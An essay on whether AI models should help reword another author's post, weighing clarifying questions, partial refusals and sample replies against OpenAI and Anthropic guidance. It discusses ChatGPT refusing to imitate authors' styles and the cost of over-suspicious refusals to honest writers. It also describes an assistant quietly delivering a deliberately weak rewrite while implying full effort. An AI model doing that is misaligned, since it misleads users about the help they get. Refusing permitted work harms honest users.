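The user can easily delete a credit line, but has to do so knowingly. If the assistant does not know who wrote the text, it can leave a blank, as in "A version of this post first appeared on [site]". Pellerin would readily fill in the blank for the trade magazine.

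A question is most useful when the answer would change what the assistant does. The assistant could ask, as any editor would, "Where will this run, and whose name goes on it?" The user may reply that it is for a library newsletter, under Joan's name. According to thezvi, the model should ask for clarification as needed under the October 2026 version of OpenAI's rules, and should check when it expects that the user might not endorse the request on reflection.

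Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two of the new version's examples. In one, a user who has told ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse later asks for a chocolate fondant. ChatGPT should ask one question and place the order if the user confirms. In the other, the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, and ChatGPT should ask nothing. An assistant could handle a byline the same way, asking one question only when something in the message conflicts. However, the user's answer settles the matter in the sweets example because they are protecting themselves, whereas Pellerin has no say in the user's answer about the byline.

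The most generous alternative is to help the user write something new. This suits a user who wanted a post for the hardware shop more than they wanted this particular post. It takes more effort from the user than a rewrite because they have to supply some experience of their own, so a user who only wants 900 words by lunchtime will not accept the offer.

#### Declining one part of a request

ChatGPT already declines part of some writing requests. In July 2026, the Ukrainian article *Ви більше не можете просити ChatGPT копіювати чийсь стиль письма і малюнків* (24tv.ua) reported on tests by the technology site Ars Technica. When asked for the opening of a story in Stephen King's style, ChatGPT refused to imitate his voice closely, but offered to write original small-town horror and then did so. It did the same for dead authors such as Dickens and Hemingway.

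US copyright law generally does not protect a style, so the request ChatGPT declined was less legally risky than a close paraphrase of a whole post. The article also reports that Google's Gemini consistently imitated authors on request, that Perplexity's models refused, and that Claude and Microsoft's Copilot agreed but added a caveat about originality.

The harmful part of a request is harder to separate when the request is for a rewording. An assistant could agree to correct and tighten Pellerin's post but refuse to make it unrecognisable. Enough tightening, though, would change most of her sentences. OpenAI, in its bomb example, also rules out declining to help and then calculating the volume of a sphere of the same size. An assistant that refused to disguise a post and then returned a thorough rewrite "for clarity" would do the same thing.

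Claude can also decline part of a task without explaining why, but it should make clear that it is not doing that part. Anthropic objects to Claude quietly giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best it can do. Claude would be doing that if it deliberately changed too little, without saying so, in the hope that Pellerin's sentences would remain searchable. Honest authors who received such a rewrite would also get worse help than they asked for.

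### Replies to three versions of the request

In the running example, with no byline in the paste, the assistant should do the work. After the new version, it could add:

> I've kept your figures and the order of your points. If you're sending this to an editor, it's worth mentioning where the first version ran.

This reply treats the user as the author and gives a real author useful advice. Believing the other 912 people means accepting that a liar also gets the whole rewrite and can ignore the advice, so the reply does very little for Pellerin.

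Now suppose that "By Joan Pellerin" is still at the top of the paste and the user signed an earlier message "Dave". The assistant could reply before rewording anything:

> The post has Joan Pellerin's byline. Should the new version run under her name too? If it's going out under someone else's, could you tell me how you're using it? Then I'll suggest how to handle the credit.

In its reply, the assistant says what it noticed without accusing anyone. Dave may be Pellerin's colleague, or she may be using his account, and either of them can explain that in a sentence. If the answer is plausible, the assistant should accept it and reword the text. If Dave says only that he is putting his own name on it, the assistant can offer a summary that credits her.

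The assistant asks the question because it needs to know which name to put at the top. But the answer may also affect whether it completes the task, and OpenAI's October 2025 rules prohibit using questions that way. If Dave lies, he gets the rewrite, but he bears more of the blame because he lied in answer to a direct question.

In the last version, the user writes "Joan Pellerin wrote this and I want to publish it as mine." No probability is needed here, since the user has supplied both facts. A suitable reply would be:

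> I can't reword Joan Pellerin's post for you to publish as your own. I could write a short summary that credits her, or help you write about late returns at your own shop. What has happened when you've asked people to return overdue tools?

This declines the request and offers something the user could publish honestly, without a lecture on plagiarism that the user has shown no sign of needing. If the user then says they were joking and really wrote the post, the assistant doesn't have to go back to trusting them. Anthropic says Claude may stay wary for the rest of a conversation after someone states a harmful purpose, even if they claim it was a joke.

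The assistant's wariness usually ends with the conversation. The user can open another one, paste the post without the name and type "I wrote this", and the assistant will see the same request as in the running example. The refusal then delays the user by only about a minute, but in refusing, the assistant has also told them plainly that a reworded post is still Pellerin's, which some users will not have known.

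### Who should stop the plagiarist

Some of the disagreement over these replies is about who should protect Pellerin. One view is that assistants should trust their users and leave plagiarism to the publishers, universities and platforms that already deal with it.

An editor who suspects a writer of plagiarism can ask for notes and early drafts, check a contract, and hear the writer's side before deciding, and the writer can appeal a wrong decision. An assistant usually has one message to go on, and a user it wrongly refuses has nobody to complain to. A publisher can also punish plagiarism by retracting an article or dropping a contributor, as the *New York Times* did with Preston, which deters other writers, while a refusal from an assistant has no such consequences.

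Both companies give this view some support. OpenAI leaves much of the job of preventing misuse to its terms of use and to monitoring outside the model, and Anthropic tells Claude that it need not be the last line of defence. OpenAI has also argued, in its account of how people use ChatGPT, that access to AI should be a basic right. Even if one rejects that claim, a suspicious assistant does more harm to honest writers who cannot afford a human editor than to those who can.

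The opposing argument is that publishers can enforce the rules only if they see some evidence, and a thorough rewrite removes most of it. The assistant saw the source, the instruction to change it and the result. Relying on a later check makes little sense when the assistant is helping the user evade it. And if the post goes on the hardware shop's website, no editor will check it.

Assistants already decline to help their users at other people's expense. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others, and it lists helping someone violate intellectual property rights among the things its staff would not want Claude to do. In another example Clubic describes from OpenAI's new rules, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers,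 and ChatGPT is not allowed to invent a death in the family. ChatGPT would be telling that lie itself, whereas with Pellerin's post the user tells the lie and the assistant writes the sentences that make it believable.

The case for trusting users is a good argument against guessing, but it is much weaker when the user has named the author and announced the plan, because a publisher would have nothing further to investigate. On the invented figures, acting on a conflicting byline together with a wish for different wording would affect 3.8 of 950 honest authors and 12 of the 50 liars. The benefit is modest and few honest authors are affected, which justifies asking a question but probably not refusing.

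The trusting view is right about the running example, where the assistant has no plain evidence to act on.

A company that builds a product on an assistant can sometimes settle the question better than either the assistant or a distant publisher. A newspaper could tell its editing tool that the users are staff working on the paper's own articles, so a reporter's byline on text pasted by an editor would not be a warning sign. A university could tell its writing tool to suggest citations whenever a student asks to have a source reworded. Anthropic allows such instructions to make Claude more or less willing to accept what users say about themselves, and gives the example of a hospital product whose users are medical teams. The newspaper and the university know who their users are and what rules they have agreed to. The user is most likely to paste Pellerin's post into a general chatbot, which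 has neither piece of information.
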